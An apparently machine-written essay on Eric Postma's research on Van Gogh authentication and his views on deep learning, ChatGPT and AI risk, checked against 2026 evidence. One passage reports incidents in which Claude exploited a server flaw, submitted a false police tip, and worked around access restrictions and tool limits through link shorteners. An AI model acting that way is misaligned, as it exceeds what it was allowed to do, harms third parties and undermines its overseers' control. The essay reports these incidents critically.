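# Eric Postma on deep learning, AI hype and AI risk

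## Postma's career and his early work on paintings, to 2009

Eric Postma is a Dutch professor of artificial intelligence who works at Tilburg University and at the Jheronimus Academy of Data Science (JADS) in 's-Hertogenbosch. He studies pattern recognition, or how people and machines find regularities in images, signals and other data and use them to classify new cases. His research has covered planets around other stars, malnutrition in children and the authenticity of paintings. He also regularly explains to general audiences what AI can and cannot do.

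Both institutions still listed him in 2026. His page on Tilburg University's research portal, *Eric Postma*, lists him as full professor under Computational Cognitive Science. His JADS page, also titled *Eric Postma* and online as late as August 2026, lists him as scientific director of a Responsible AI lab and, together with Uzay Kaymak, of ILUSTRE, a project that uses AI to speed up the energy and water transition in the Caribbean. Staff pages can be out of date, so these don't quite prove that he still held the posts in December, but there is no evidence that he had left them.

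Eric Postma is easily confused with Marie Šafář Postma, who is also a Tilburg professor with a JADS affiliation. She headed the department where, according to Tilburg University's *Department Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence*, he led the research on deep learning for perception. In *De wetenschapper krijgt een nieuwe rol*, Baijens (2026) quotes Marie, not Eric, on her worries about AI agents that carry out whole research projects.

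Most of what Eric Postma has told the public about AI comes from friendly settings, such as interviews that his own university published and lectures like the one in Eindhoven that Studium Generale Eindhoven's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced. Interviewers employed by the same university seldom press for evidence. His research, which goes back to the early 1990s, is often a better guide to the reasons behind his opinions.

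### From physics to neural networks

Postma first studied theoretical physics in Nijmegen. In Tilburg University's *Postma's patterns* (August 2020), he explained that Einstein's popular book on relativity concerned perception at extremely high velocities, and that he found he cared more about perception in everyday life. So he switched to psychology and then to the brand-new cognitive science programme, which he thought "a bit soft", and he took a minor in computer science.

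He needed the mathematics for neural networks, which are models made of many simple units joined by connections whose strengths are adjusted during training. Researchers at Nijmegen had little interest in them and preferred models built from IF-THEN rules, like those in an ordinary computer program, so Postma went to Leiden for his master's thesis.

Suppose a program has to sort paintings into genuine and forged using brushstroke density and colour contrast, both measured on an invented scale. A programmer who works with rules might write "IF density is above 2, THEN forged". The programmer chooses the threshold of 2 and has to choose another if it turns out to be wrong.

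A neural network with a single unit starts without any such threshold. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "forged" if the total is above zero and "genuine" otherwise. Suppose the weights and the constant start at zero. The first example is a forgery with density 3 and contrast 1. The total is zero, so the network wrongly outputs "genuine". When the network misses a forgery, the training procedure adds the measurements to the weights, which become 3 and 1, and adds 1 to the constant. The second example is a genuine painting with density 1 and contrast 2. It scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the network wrongly outputs "forged". The procedure now subtracts the measurements from the weights and 1 from the constant, which leaves weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of zero. With these values the network classifies both examples correctly (the forgery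 scores 5, the genuine painting 0), and it classifies a new painting with density 4 and contrast 2 as forged, with a score of 6. The procedure derived these weights from the examples without anyone choosing them, and different examples could have produced different weights.

Machine learning covers methods like this, in which a computer derives its rules from examples rather than getting them from a programmer. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, each building on the features found by the previous one. In a picture, these features might be edges first, then strokes, then whole textures or objects. Postma describes deep learning as the neural networks of his student days, prominent again under a new name. The principle is the same, though the networks are now far larger.

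Postma designed his own first networks to model covert attention rather than to sort examples. Covert attention is the ability to attend to one part of a scene without moving the eyes, and psychologists compare it to a spotlight. He did this work at Maastricht, where he joined Jaap van den Herik, a computer scientist known for his work on computer chess. *Dynamic Gating in Vision* (Postma, van den Herik and Hudson, 1992) combines two existing ideas to model such a spotlight. One network processes the image coarsely and finds the most conspicuous region through a series of local contests, in which the strongest signal moves up a layer. The path of the winning signal then opens and closes gates in a second, finer network, which shifts the chosen patch to a fixed output position. A single recogniser at that position can then serve the whole field of view, instead of a separate one at every spot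 where an object might appear.

They tested the first half of this on a grid of 16 by 16 points, with one target of value 1.0 among random distractors of up to 0.9. The network settled on the target more often than on any other point, and it did best with a moderate amount of internal noise. With too little noise it stuck to distractors, and with too much it became unstable. The designers had worked out the wiring themselves from findings about the visual system, so the network did not learn from examples. The same line of work led to Postma's doctoral thesis, *SCAN*, which he completed under Van den Herik in September 1994.

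In the following years he also did research on games, including work on a neural network that helped a chess program choose which moves to examine first. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Eric Postma*, he followed Van den Herik to Tilburg in 2008 to establish a new research centre. By then paintings had become a large part of his research.

### Putting numbers on Van Gogh

The idea came from a visit to the Van Gogh Museum in Amsterdam. Postma noticed that the experts kept referring to the "rhythm" of Van Gogh's brushwork but could not quite put into words what it was. IF-THEN programming does not work in such cases, because programmers cannot write down a rule that the experts cannot state. He wanted an algorithm that would pick up the pattern from the texture of the paint.

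The project aimed from the start to help experts judge the authenticity of paintings. *AUTHENTIC*, by Berezhnoy, Postma and van den Herik, described it as a collection of software tools for this purpose and reported an early finding that the brushstroke shapes in Van Gogh's paintings fell into two main clusters. Igor Berezhnoy, a mathematician from Ukraine, did much of the work as his doctoral research, first at Maastricht and then at Tilburg. The Dutch research council NWO funded the work, according to the trade magazine Computable, and the Van Gogh Museum and the Kröller-Müller Museum were closely involved.

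Colour was one of the two things Berezhnoy measured. Van Gogh had learned from books on colour theory that complementary colours reinforce each other. The Van Gogh Museum's *Van Gogh's Sunflowers* lists the pairs as red and green, yellow and purple, and blue and orange. Art historians agree that he began to set such colours side by side to bring out contours, especially in his French period. In a conference version of *Computer analysis of Van Gogh's complementary colours*, Berezhnoy, Postma and van den Herik (2004) measured this habit with a single number for each painting.

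Their program first splits the digital image into one image for brightness, one for the balance between red and green, and one for the balance between blue and yellow. It then runs Gabor filters over the two colour images only. These filters are small striped templates that respond strongly wherever the colour changes sharply in a particular direction. The program uses four directions (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals) and four sizes, from 8 by 8 to 64 by 64 pixels, to pick up both fine outlines and broad boundaries. For each colour image, it takes the total energy of the responses, averages it over directions and sizes, and divides by the number of pixels so that larger pictures don't score higher just because of their size. The sum of the two results is the painting's "opponency value". A blue contour on an orange field raises this value far more than a yellow stroke would, because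 it creates a much larger change between blue and yellow.

Across 617 digitised oil paintings, the values followed the pattern that art experts had already described. The later journal article, *Computer analysis of Van Gogh's complementary colours* (Berezhnoy, Postma and van den Herik, 2007), again found the expected pattern in a smaller but better controlled set of 145 colour-calibrated reproductions. This is good evidence that the values measure what they should, but much weaker evidence that they can detect forgeries, because a careful forger would copy the colour pairs along with everything else.

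The other method, the Prevailing Orientation Extraction Technique (POET), determines the direction of the brushstrokes. A circular filter, which favours no direction, first brings out the strokes in the image. A second stage finds the prevailing orientation at each place, producing a map of how the strokes run across the canvas. Berezhnoy and his supervisors compared these orientations with human judgements and could not distinguish the program's performance from that of people.

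None of this quite captured "rhythm". Jia Li and James Wang of Pennsylvania State University later came closer with *Rhythmic brushstrokes distinguish van Gogh from his contemporaries* (2012), written with colleagues. They extracted individual strokes automatically and defined rhythm in a way a computer can check, as regularly shaped, tightly packed strokes that form a repetitive pattern. Van Gogh's brushwork is strongly rhythmic by that standard, so the museum's experts had been describing a real feature of his work.

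### The forgery test

Li and Wang knew Postma's work first-hand. In May 2007 the Van Gogh Museum held what the American television programme NOVA scienceNOW called the first international workshop on computer image processing for art, and Postma directed the technical presentation. The two Dutch museums had given several university groups 101 high-resolution greyscale scans. In *Image Processing for Artist Identification*, Johnson, Hendriks and colleagues (2008) described what three of the groups did with them, and judged such tools to be "in the earliest stages of development". The set was poorly suited to detecting forgeries because it contained 82 paintings by Van Gogh, only 6 by others and 13 on which the experts were unsure. A program that always answered "Van Gogh" would have been right on 93% of the undisputed works.

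NOVA then arranged its own test, described in PBS's *Art Authentication* (2008). The programme makers commissioned Charlotte Caspers, an expert in reconstructing historical paintings, to copy Van Gogh's *The Reaper*. The museum does not let artists paint in front of the originals, so Caspers worked from digital photographs, enlarging them to follow each stroke. Teams from Princeton, Penn State and Maastricht received scans of the copy and five genuine Van Goghs. They had less than a week, and all three teams identified the copy.

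According to the programme, Postma's software scanned the whole painting for contrast, assigning a large number to a sharp transition, such as a dark branch against a light sky, and a small one to a soft transition. It did this for strokes at six different angles and combined the results into a map on which overlapping strokes showed up bright. Imitations were recognisable by their excess, which Postma explained by saying that deliberate mimicry is no longer natural and that people who attempt it "tend to overdo it".

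His main example was a forgery from Otto Wacker, a German art dealer who was behind about 30 fake Van Goghs in the 1920s. To imitate Van Gogh's thick paint, the forger built up layers of white lead and then put bright colours on top. The fakes deceived the leading Van Gogh experts for a few years. On Postma's map, the Wacker picture had ten times as many overlapping strokes as Van Gogh's *The Bedroom*, though *The Bedroom* is an easy comparison because it has broad areas of plain wall and floor.

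All three teams identified the imitation, which is impressive because each had a one-in-six chance of guessing correctly. But they knew that the set contained an imitation and only had to find the oddest of six pictures. A museum has a harder task, since it usually has one doubtful canvas and doesn't know whether it is genuine. Looking for too many brushstrokes also works only if the painter was trying to imitate Van Gogh. In the 1970s the Van Gogh Museum bought a view of the IJ in Amsterdam that turned out to be a nineteenth-century painting with a forged signature. Its painter wasn't imitating Van Gogh, so had no reason to use too many strokes.

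On July 8, 2008, Postma answered viewers' questions in the online question-and-answer pages of PBS's *Art Authentication* (2008). Caspers had copied an existing picture, and one viewer asked about an expert forger who invents a new, "undiscovered" Van Gogh. Postma replied that Wacker's *The Sea at Saintes-Maries* was the best example of such a case and that the algorithms had detected it in the same way, by its excess of prominent strokes. His answer is reasonable, but the result is weaker than the Caspers test because he had introduced the Wacker picture on television as a known fake. A better result would have been to find a forgery that everyone still took for genuine. Postma hoped to suggest one to the museum's experts soon, but did not have one yet.

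In other answers he described the limits of the method. An analysis needed a sufficiently large set of paintings, preferably including works by similar painters of the same style or period. It also needed large colour slides taken under standard lighting. The program analyses only photographs, so a difference in lighting could look like a difference in brushwork. He called the hesitation of museums "fully justifiable", since the algorithms were still under development. Their results should be considered alongside those from dating the wood, tracing the canvas to its roll, checking the chain of owners, analysing the pigments and taking X-rays. He told a viewer who asked about dating paint that he was not an art expert.

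Postma was bolder about paintings he had not tried. When asked about Jackson Pollock, who dripped his paint and used no brush, he was convinced that the algorithms could help, because they measured the visual properties of a surface and did not need to recognise strokes. In the broadcast he had also praised computers for scanning a painting "in a completely unbiased way". A program treats every part of a canvas alike, but what it counts as typical Van Gogh depends on the paintings people have given it. Postma would stress this problem in later years.

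Berezhnoy received his doctorate in December 2009 for *Digital analysis of paintings* (2009), supervised by Postma and Van den Herik. Tilburg University's announcement, *Computer identifies authentic Van Gogh*, described the techniques as "just as effective" as an art historian's eye in identifying authentic paintings. The comparison of POET with people supports a narrower claim, that the program detects the direction of a brushstroke about as well as a person does. Art historians have to do much more than that to judge authenticity. Berezhnoy himself stressed that digital technology would never replace them.

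Both of his methods suited this modest role because an art historian can look at a map of stroke directions, or a score for complementary colours, and see what it refers to. In *Texton-based analysis of paintings* (2010), Postma and his doctoral student Laurens van der Maaten had a program learn a set of small texture patches from a collection of paintings and describe each canvas by how often every patch occurred. The technique worked on Van Gogh and his contemporaries, but art experts could not easily interpret the results, so the two researchers had to devise separate ways to visualise them.

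## What deep learning can and cannot do: his statements up to 2022

Postma gave a free public lecture on AI in Maastricht on 15 April 2019. In the announcement, Maastricht University's *Threats and Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers described deep learning as the "current innovative core" of AI. They promised a history of the field and some applications, then its limitations and threats, and finally the opportunities it offers to improve the world, but they did not name the threats. (The announcement gives no year, but Maastricht University's *Past events* lists the lecture shortly after an event of 29 March 2019.)

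In an interview that Tilburg University published on 24 August 2020, Postma wanted to give people a more realistic picture of AI. He called prophecies of robots ruling the world in thirty years "sheer nonsense". He reasoned that AI systems detect patterns very well but "utterly lack understanding of how this planet fits together", which people have to work out. According to Roelofs in *Behind the Tech of ChatGPT*, Postma later attributed many concerns about AI to misconceptions.

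### Patterns without understanding

Postma knew from his own research how good AI could be at recognising patterns. With Koko Visser and Bas Bosma, he was testing whether it could find exoplanets, the planets of other stars, in data from NASA's Kepler and TESS satellites. The satellites record a star's brightness, which dips slightly when a planet passes in front of the star. With a star like the Sun, the dip is about 1% for a Jupiter-sized planet and less than 0.01% for an Earth-sized one. People are good at spotting such dips, and a neural network can learn to spot them from labelled examples.

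But two stars that orbit each other can produce a similar dip. A network trained only on curves labelled "planet" or "no planet" can't infer what else might dim a star. An astronomer who knows how orbits work can think of the second star and decide what to measure next. Postma didn't define understanding in the interview, but he probably meant something close to this.

He thought AI could be useful despite its lack of understanding. With Hezha Mohammedkhan, Hein Fleuren and the aid organisation Welthungerhilfe, he was developing an algorithm to recognise malnutrition in children from just a few photographs. Through JADS he worked on detecting deforestation, and on tracing plastic in rivers with The Ocean Cleanup. In all these projects, people decide how to act on the patterns the computer finds. The projects mattered more to him than commercial uses of AI, and he hoped that the extra money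 for AI after the COVID-19 pandemic would go mainly towards preventing a climate catastrophe.

### Toothbrushes from poor countries

His main example of a failure was toothbrush recognition. He told the interviewer that object recognition systems from Google, Facebook and other companies expertly recognise toothbrushes from rich countries but fail completely to recognise those from poor countries. This is dataset bias, a systematic error caused by training examples that represent some cases better than others.

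Suppose that 95 of every 100 training photos of toothbrushes show a washbasin, and that only 5 of every 100 photos of other things do. A program that detects only the washbasin will be right 95% of the time. Training rewards this shortcut because it works on the photos available. The same program will miss nearly all toothbrushes in homes where people keep them in a cup outdoors.

Postma did not name a study, but he was most likely referring to *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), by Terrance DeVries and colleagues at Facebook, including Postma's former doctoral student Laurens van der Maaten. They tested commercial recognition services, including Google's, on photos of household items from homes in some 50 countries. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for the poorest households than for the richest, and 15 to 20 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for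 the United States. Some objects, such as dish soap, looked different in poorer homes, and others appeared in unexpected places, such as toothbrushes outside bathrooms. The gap is serious, but "altogether fail" overstates it. That phrase may be the interviewer's, since the passage is a paraphrase.

According to the interview, the problem lies entirely in how people train AI systems, not in the systems themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI lacks understanding. Someone who has only seen toothbrushes in bathrooms will still recognise one in a kitchen, because they know what it is for. If a system can't do this, it needs either something that photos cannot supply or more and better photos. Postma's remark about training suggests the second. But if better training can fix the toothbrush problem, it is unclear why it could never provide an understanding of other things.

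### The missing assumptions

Even if the AI systems of 2020 understood nothing at all, Postma's argument that robots cannot rule the world in 2050 needs at least two more assumptions, which he did not state. One is that AI will not gain understanding by then, either by learning patterns or in some other way. The other is that a machine without understanding cannot become competent enough to be dangerous.

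There is a good case for the first assumption. A network adjusts its weights to reduce its errors on its training examples, and a shortcut like the washbasin can reduce those errors just as much as real knowledge. Observation alone also often doesn't show what causes what. A model that has learned only that umbrellas and wet streets go together could not predict whether banning umbrellas would keep the streets dry.

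The case against it starts from the same training procedure. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, could memorise that 37 × 48 is 1,776. But there are far too many multiplications to memorise, so at some point the only way to make fewer errors is to learn how to multiply. Similarly, a model that has to predict the steps of many different proofs may do best by learning how to reason. To tell whether a model has learned such a procedure or only a shortcut, researchers have to test it on problems unlike those it has seen.

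The second assumption is weaker. Chess programs beat the best human players without knowing what a game is, and Postma, who had researched computer chess, was in a good position to know this. How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do, whether or not it understands anything in a deeper sense.

### The evidence of late 2026

Mathematics is now the best test of the first assumption, since a model cannot copy the answer to an open problem from its training data. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder recalled that people mocked language models a few years ago because they could not multiply reliably. By December 2026 AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the distribution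 of prime numbers and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

On 6 October OpenAI had already released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. It made no progress on most of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching through many cases.

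The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in two of the solutions. He replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he called the two solutions "deeply creative" and wrote that the problems "could not be farther apart". The model did reuse a pattern from the literature, as a defender of Postma could point out, but Sauer also repeated a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they apply again and again. If using an old trick in an unexpected place counts as understanding when Sauer does it, it seems it should also count when a machine does. The word "utterly" then no longer fits, at least if understanding means being able to work out something new.

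Outside mathematics the evidence is more mixed. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In METR's original chart the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. An update in November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities useful for AI research were still improving fast.

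In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons thus make part of the earlier progress look more impressive than it was. This does not apply to the latest gains, because above 30 minutes longer tasks are harder for AI.

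Results on tasks that need judgement fit Postma's view better. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving even at tasks like these. METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

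Data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work show an even larger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. An extrapolation from METR's measurements gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data. Some of the difference may come from assignments that no one could have completed, an objection that Naam addresses. But real work also comes with vague instructions and often has no automatic way to check the result, so an AI that can prove theorems may still be unreliable at it.

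### Robots in 2050

Being good at mathematics is a long way from ruling the world. To do that, machines would have to act against what people want and keep doing so while people tried to stop them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides some evidence on the first of these. During tests and internal use, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web-fetching tool.

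In one case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip ended up as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

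Anthropic attributed most of these incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, and none of the incidents looks like an attempt to gain power. Still, they count against Postma's view that AI's lack of understanding is reassuring. A person would have known what a false murder tip could mean for a grieving family, and if Claude did not understand this, that made it more troublesome.

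Nothing that happened in 2026 can refute his prediction, which runs to 2050, but he was too certain of it. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, found even a single year difficult to forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026 she guessed that the longest AI time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and her forecast already felt "much too conservative". In November Kinniment and colleagues reported that such abilities were also getting harder to measure, which makes these forecasts difficult even to check. If a specialist can be this unsure about ten months, "sheer nonsense" is a very strong claim about thirty years. Postma could more safely have called robot rule unlikely, or pointed out that nobody had good grounds for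 the date.

*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2026) assesses three other common reasons to doubt existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The Distraction Argument is that talk of such risks draws attention away from current problems. The Argument from Human Frailty is that the danger lies in people and how they use AI. The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is that people would have several chances to step in before a catastrophe. Postma's argument differs from these because it depends on what machines are unable to do. Someone who expects very capable AI can accept any of the other three, and would not have to give up that argument when a machine helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

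Pim Haselager, a professor of AI in Nijmegen, holds a view close to Postma's but draws a different conclusion. In a 2025 interview in Vox, *When it comes to AI, we are a bit like children*, he did not expect genuine understanding, sentience or general intelligence in machines any time soon. But he compared AI to a chainsaw, which can do a lot of damage without deciding anything, and its users to children. He thought that worrying about superintelligence was itself dangerous, because it takes attention away from the power that AI gives to large companies and their chief executives. His view holds up better in 2026 than Postma's, since he never inferred that machines without understanding are harmless. The chainsaw comparison is limited, however, because AI systems can look for ways around their safeguards and a chainsaw can't.

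### Who should check AI systems

Postma also worried about present-day AI. In the 2020 interview he said it was time for "democratic and independent checks" on systems such as Google's. He had for some time been calling for a central certification authority, either national or European. Its staff would need to understand both people and technology, and he regretted that most policymakers and politicians have no technical background.

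The toothbrush example shows why an outside check could help. Suppose a system recognises 90% of objects from rich countries and 70% of those from poor ones. If 95% of its maker's test photos come from rich countries, the overall score is 89%, which hides the gap. An independent examiner could demand a separate score for each group.

Others in the Netherlands had similar ideas. KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, held a meeting about an AI quality mark at Tilburg University on 27 March 2019, with a demonstration on the programme (KNVI, 2019). There is no sign that Postma took part.

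The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does some of what he wanted. It sets the strictest requirements for high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan. Makers of these systems must examine their training data for possible biases, and each system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

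Haselager called the EU's digital rules a serious attempt to be the adult in the room, but doubted that the adult could be everywhere. The rules also fall short of Postma's idea of a central authority. For most high-risk uses, the maker assesses the system itself, and an independent body is involved only in certain cases, such as some biometric systems and medical devices. The Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models but does not certify their products. An ordinary program that recognises objects in photos is not high-risk under the AI Act, so one that cannot recognise toothbrushes from poor countries would still need no certificate.

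## ChatGPT and generative AI: his statements from late 2022

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. By 22 March 2023, the committee for Digital Affairs of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House of Representatives, was planning a masterclass on it, according to a committee document (Tweede Kamer, 2023). The minutes of the Tweede Kamer show that on 28 March the MP Rajkowski began a speech with sentences that chatbots had unexpectedly produced in the preceding weeks, such as "I want to be human" and "Please be my friend". A motion in the same debate, printed in Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2023), asked the cabinet to list AI's negative effects.

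The hour-long public masterclass took place on 19 April. According to the agenda, Tweede Kamer's *Masterclass ChatGPT* (2023), Postma was to explain how ChatGPT works and place it in the broader context of AI. Arjan Goudsblom of TechLeap, which supports Dutch start-ups, was to discuss business uses, and José van Dijck, a professor of media and digital society in Utrecht, the consequences for education and the media. Three weeks later, in Tweede Kamer's *Stand van zaken brief omtrent ontwikkelingen AI* (2023), the committee asked two members of the government for an update on AI, but it is unclear whether this request was connected to the masterclass.

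Postma recalled the session in a Tilburg University interview of 12 June 2023, *AI is our core business; our university links people with technology*. He had tried to explain ChatGPT intuitively, and one MP had said it was almost like magic. Postma sympathised, since even researchers cannot yet explain everything about the technology, but he insisted that it was not magic and that sharing knowledge takes away the mystique. He also thought politicians should be critical of such innovations.

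### From predicting words to answering questions

The large language model behind ChatGPT began as a program for predicting the next word. The Brussels AI professor Van Eecke (2025) illustrated this in a talk for schoolteachers, *Onder de motorkap van ChatGPT*, with an unfinished sentence about freshly baked biscuits. The missing last word could be "crisp".

Suppose the model gives "crisp" a probability of 20%, and the text it is learning from does continue with "crisp". The training procedure calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 1.6. If the model had given "crisp" only 1%, the penalty would have been 4.6. For every weight in the network, the procedure works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the penalty, and it shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Then it moves on to another word. Nobody has to label the examples,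 because the text already contains the right answer, so the model can be trained on enormous amounts of text. GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT from 2020, had 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion words and parts of words.

Inside the network, each word is a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts, like "biscuit" and "cake", end up with similar lists. The layers of the network then adjust each list to fit the rest of the passage, so that "bank" gets different numbers in a text about rivers than in one about loans. The program writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and predicting again.

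A model with only this training makes a poor chatbot. If someone types "What is the capital of Peru?", it may continue with another quiz question, as many texts do. OpenAI therefore had people write examples of good answers, and trained the model to predict those as well. The model then produced several answers to the same question, and people ranked them. OpenAI trained a second network to score answers in line with these rankings. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores, so people should prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the weights of the language model to make its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from what it had learned before.

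These steps explain some of ChatGPT's early weaknesses. In January 2023, the language researcher Jelle Zuidema told lecturers in Amsterdam that ChatGPT produces plausible continuations, is designed to make its users happy and is not optimised for truth, according to Wiersma and Dawitz's summary in *ChatGPT workshop voor docenten* (2023). If the people who rank the answers miss a mistake, they may rank a fluent wrong answer above a clumsy correct one.

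They also make the chatbots Rajkowski quoted less mysterious. People have written many stories in which a machine longs to be human, and a model trained on them can easily continue a conversation about its own wishes in the same way. Postma's remedy of explaining the technology works well for worries of this kind.

### "A PR stunt"

In the June interview, Postma called ChatGPT "a PR stunt" meant to make this form of AI better known to the public and more widely applicable. He said the underlying technology was "not all that new" and that researchers had worked with language models for many years, including at Tilburg.

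He was mostly right about the technology. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that ChatGPT uses, in 2017. In January 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a model trained on human rankings, and it later trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. For the November release, OpenAI added training on conversations and a free website that anyone could use without programming.

But "many years" describes word prediction better than it describes training on human rankings, which was fairly recent. That training accounted for much of what made these models useful to ordinary people. When OpenAI tested InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

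Postma also said that ChatGPT came as no surprise to Tilburg University. On its podcast page, *Listen to the science podcast about ChatGPT*, the university introduced it as having appeared "as if out of nowhere". Both can be true, since specialists knew the earlier models and most other people did not. According to Roelofs, researchers had only wondered when such a system would come and in what form.

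By 2026 ChatGPT and its competitors had changed how students work. Silvestri (2026), in *Tweede Kamer wil landelijke AI-strategie voor mbo en hoger onderwijs*, cites RTL Nieuws research which found that students had used a chatbot to write all or part of more than half of the past year's master's theses. Such figures are hard to verify because, as Grefkens (2026) reports in *Een tekst van een mens herkennen?*, recognising a human text is harder than people thought, especially when an AI has been told to write as humanly as possible. But several universities, including Tilburg, have built their own chatbots, and on 3 November 2026 a large majority of the House voted for a national AI strategy for vocational and higher education. Postma's phrase "PR stunt" may describe ChatGPT's launch but greatly understates its effect, which he probably never meant the phrase to cover, since later in the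 same interview he compared the technology to a tsunami.

### What his colleagues expected

Two other Tilburg researchers sounded more impressed in Univers' *The impact of a new 'writing robot'*, an interview from ChatGPT's early days. Emiel Krahmer, a professor in the Department of Cognition and Communication, said the system was new because it could answer a seemingly infinite number of questions. He had given it an exam, and it scored a nine on the Dutch scale of one to ten. He also warned that it often made mistakes and was "not an oracle", and he compared it to a calculator or a spell checker, but much more general.

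Chris van der Lee, who had just received his doctorate for work on automatic text generation, considered next-word prediction a fairly simple idea but expected large consequences, including for search engines. He doubted that ChatGPT could write a doctoral thesis, because research requires new hypotheses and new data. "This system cannot do that", he said.

That was a fair description of the first ChatGPT but not of its successors. In December 2026 Baijens reported that linked AI agents can carry out every step of a research project without human researchers, from formulating hypotheses to presenting conclusions. Postma's statements from 2023 have held up better than Van der Lee's, partly because he said less about what ChatGPT would be unable to do.

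### Misconceptions on two sides

In a lecture that the university put online on 31 May 2023, Postma set out to explain how ChatGPT works and to compare artificial with human intelligence. According to Roelofs's summary, he said that misconceptions about what AI can do now and in the future often fuel concerns about it. He attributed these misconceptions both to scholars without a technical background, who do not fully understand how AI works, and to scholars with one, who do not fully understand how complex people and societies are.

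The second half of this is the more original, and a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton illustrates it well. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. He knew the technology extremely well but misjudged the profession. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scans, but radiologists also perform procedures and advise other doctors, and hospitals still employ them.

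The theory is a weak argument against worrying, though, because explaining where a concern comes from doesn't settle whether it is justified. Misconceptions can also make people worry too little. Van der Lee had the technical background and still gave no hint of how soon AI would take on research, and Postma's own dismissal of doom predictions in 2020 was far too confident. His colleague Marie Šafář Postma told Baijens that she was concerned about keeping AI-run research transparent, verifiable and valid, and it is hard to see what misconception could be behind that concern.

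There is also a tension with Postma's admission in the June interview that researchers do not yet fully understand some aspects of the technology. Researchers know exactly how the training works and can read every weight in a trained model, but they usually can't tell from the weights why the model gave one answer rather than another, or what else it has learned to do. Knowing the training procedure is enough to say that ChatGPT isn't magic. But to call someone's view of AI's future abilities a misconception, Postma would need to know a good deal about what such models can learn, which is what researchers understand least.

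Experts with similar technical knowledge disagreed about this at the time. In *Generative AI*, a set of slides from October 2023, the Amsterdam machine-learning professor Welling (2023) credited language models with a broad form of intelligence and added "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in brackets. In October 2025, the science journalist Bennie Mols described the years since then as a development from "chance parrot" to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which explains part of this development. Explaining ChatGPT only through word prediction and human rankings was reasonable in 2023 but is incomplete today.

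(Krahmer's complaint in Univers that "we have no insight" into the model was about something else, namely that OpenAI did not disclose how it had built the system or what text it had used. The company could fix that by publishing the details, and researchers would still have trouble explaining the answers.)

### Silence on the open letters

Two public appeals from the same months would have been a good test of his theory. In its pause letter, dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In a one-sentence statement on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed the second.

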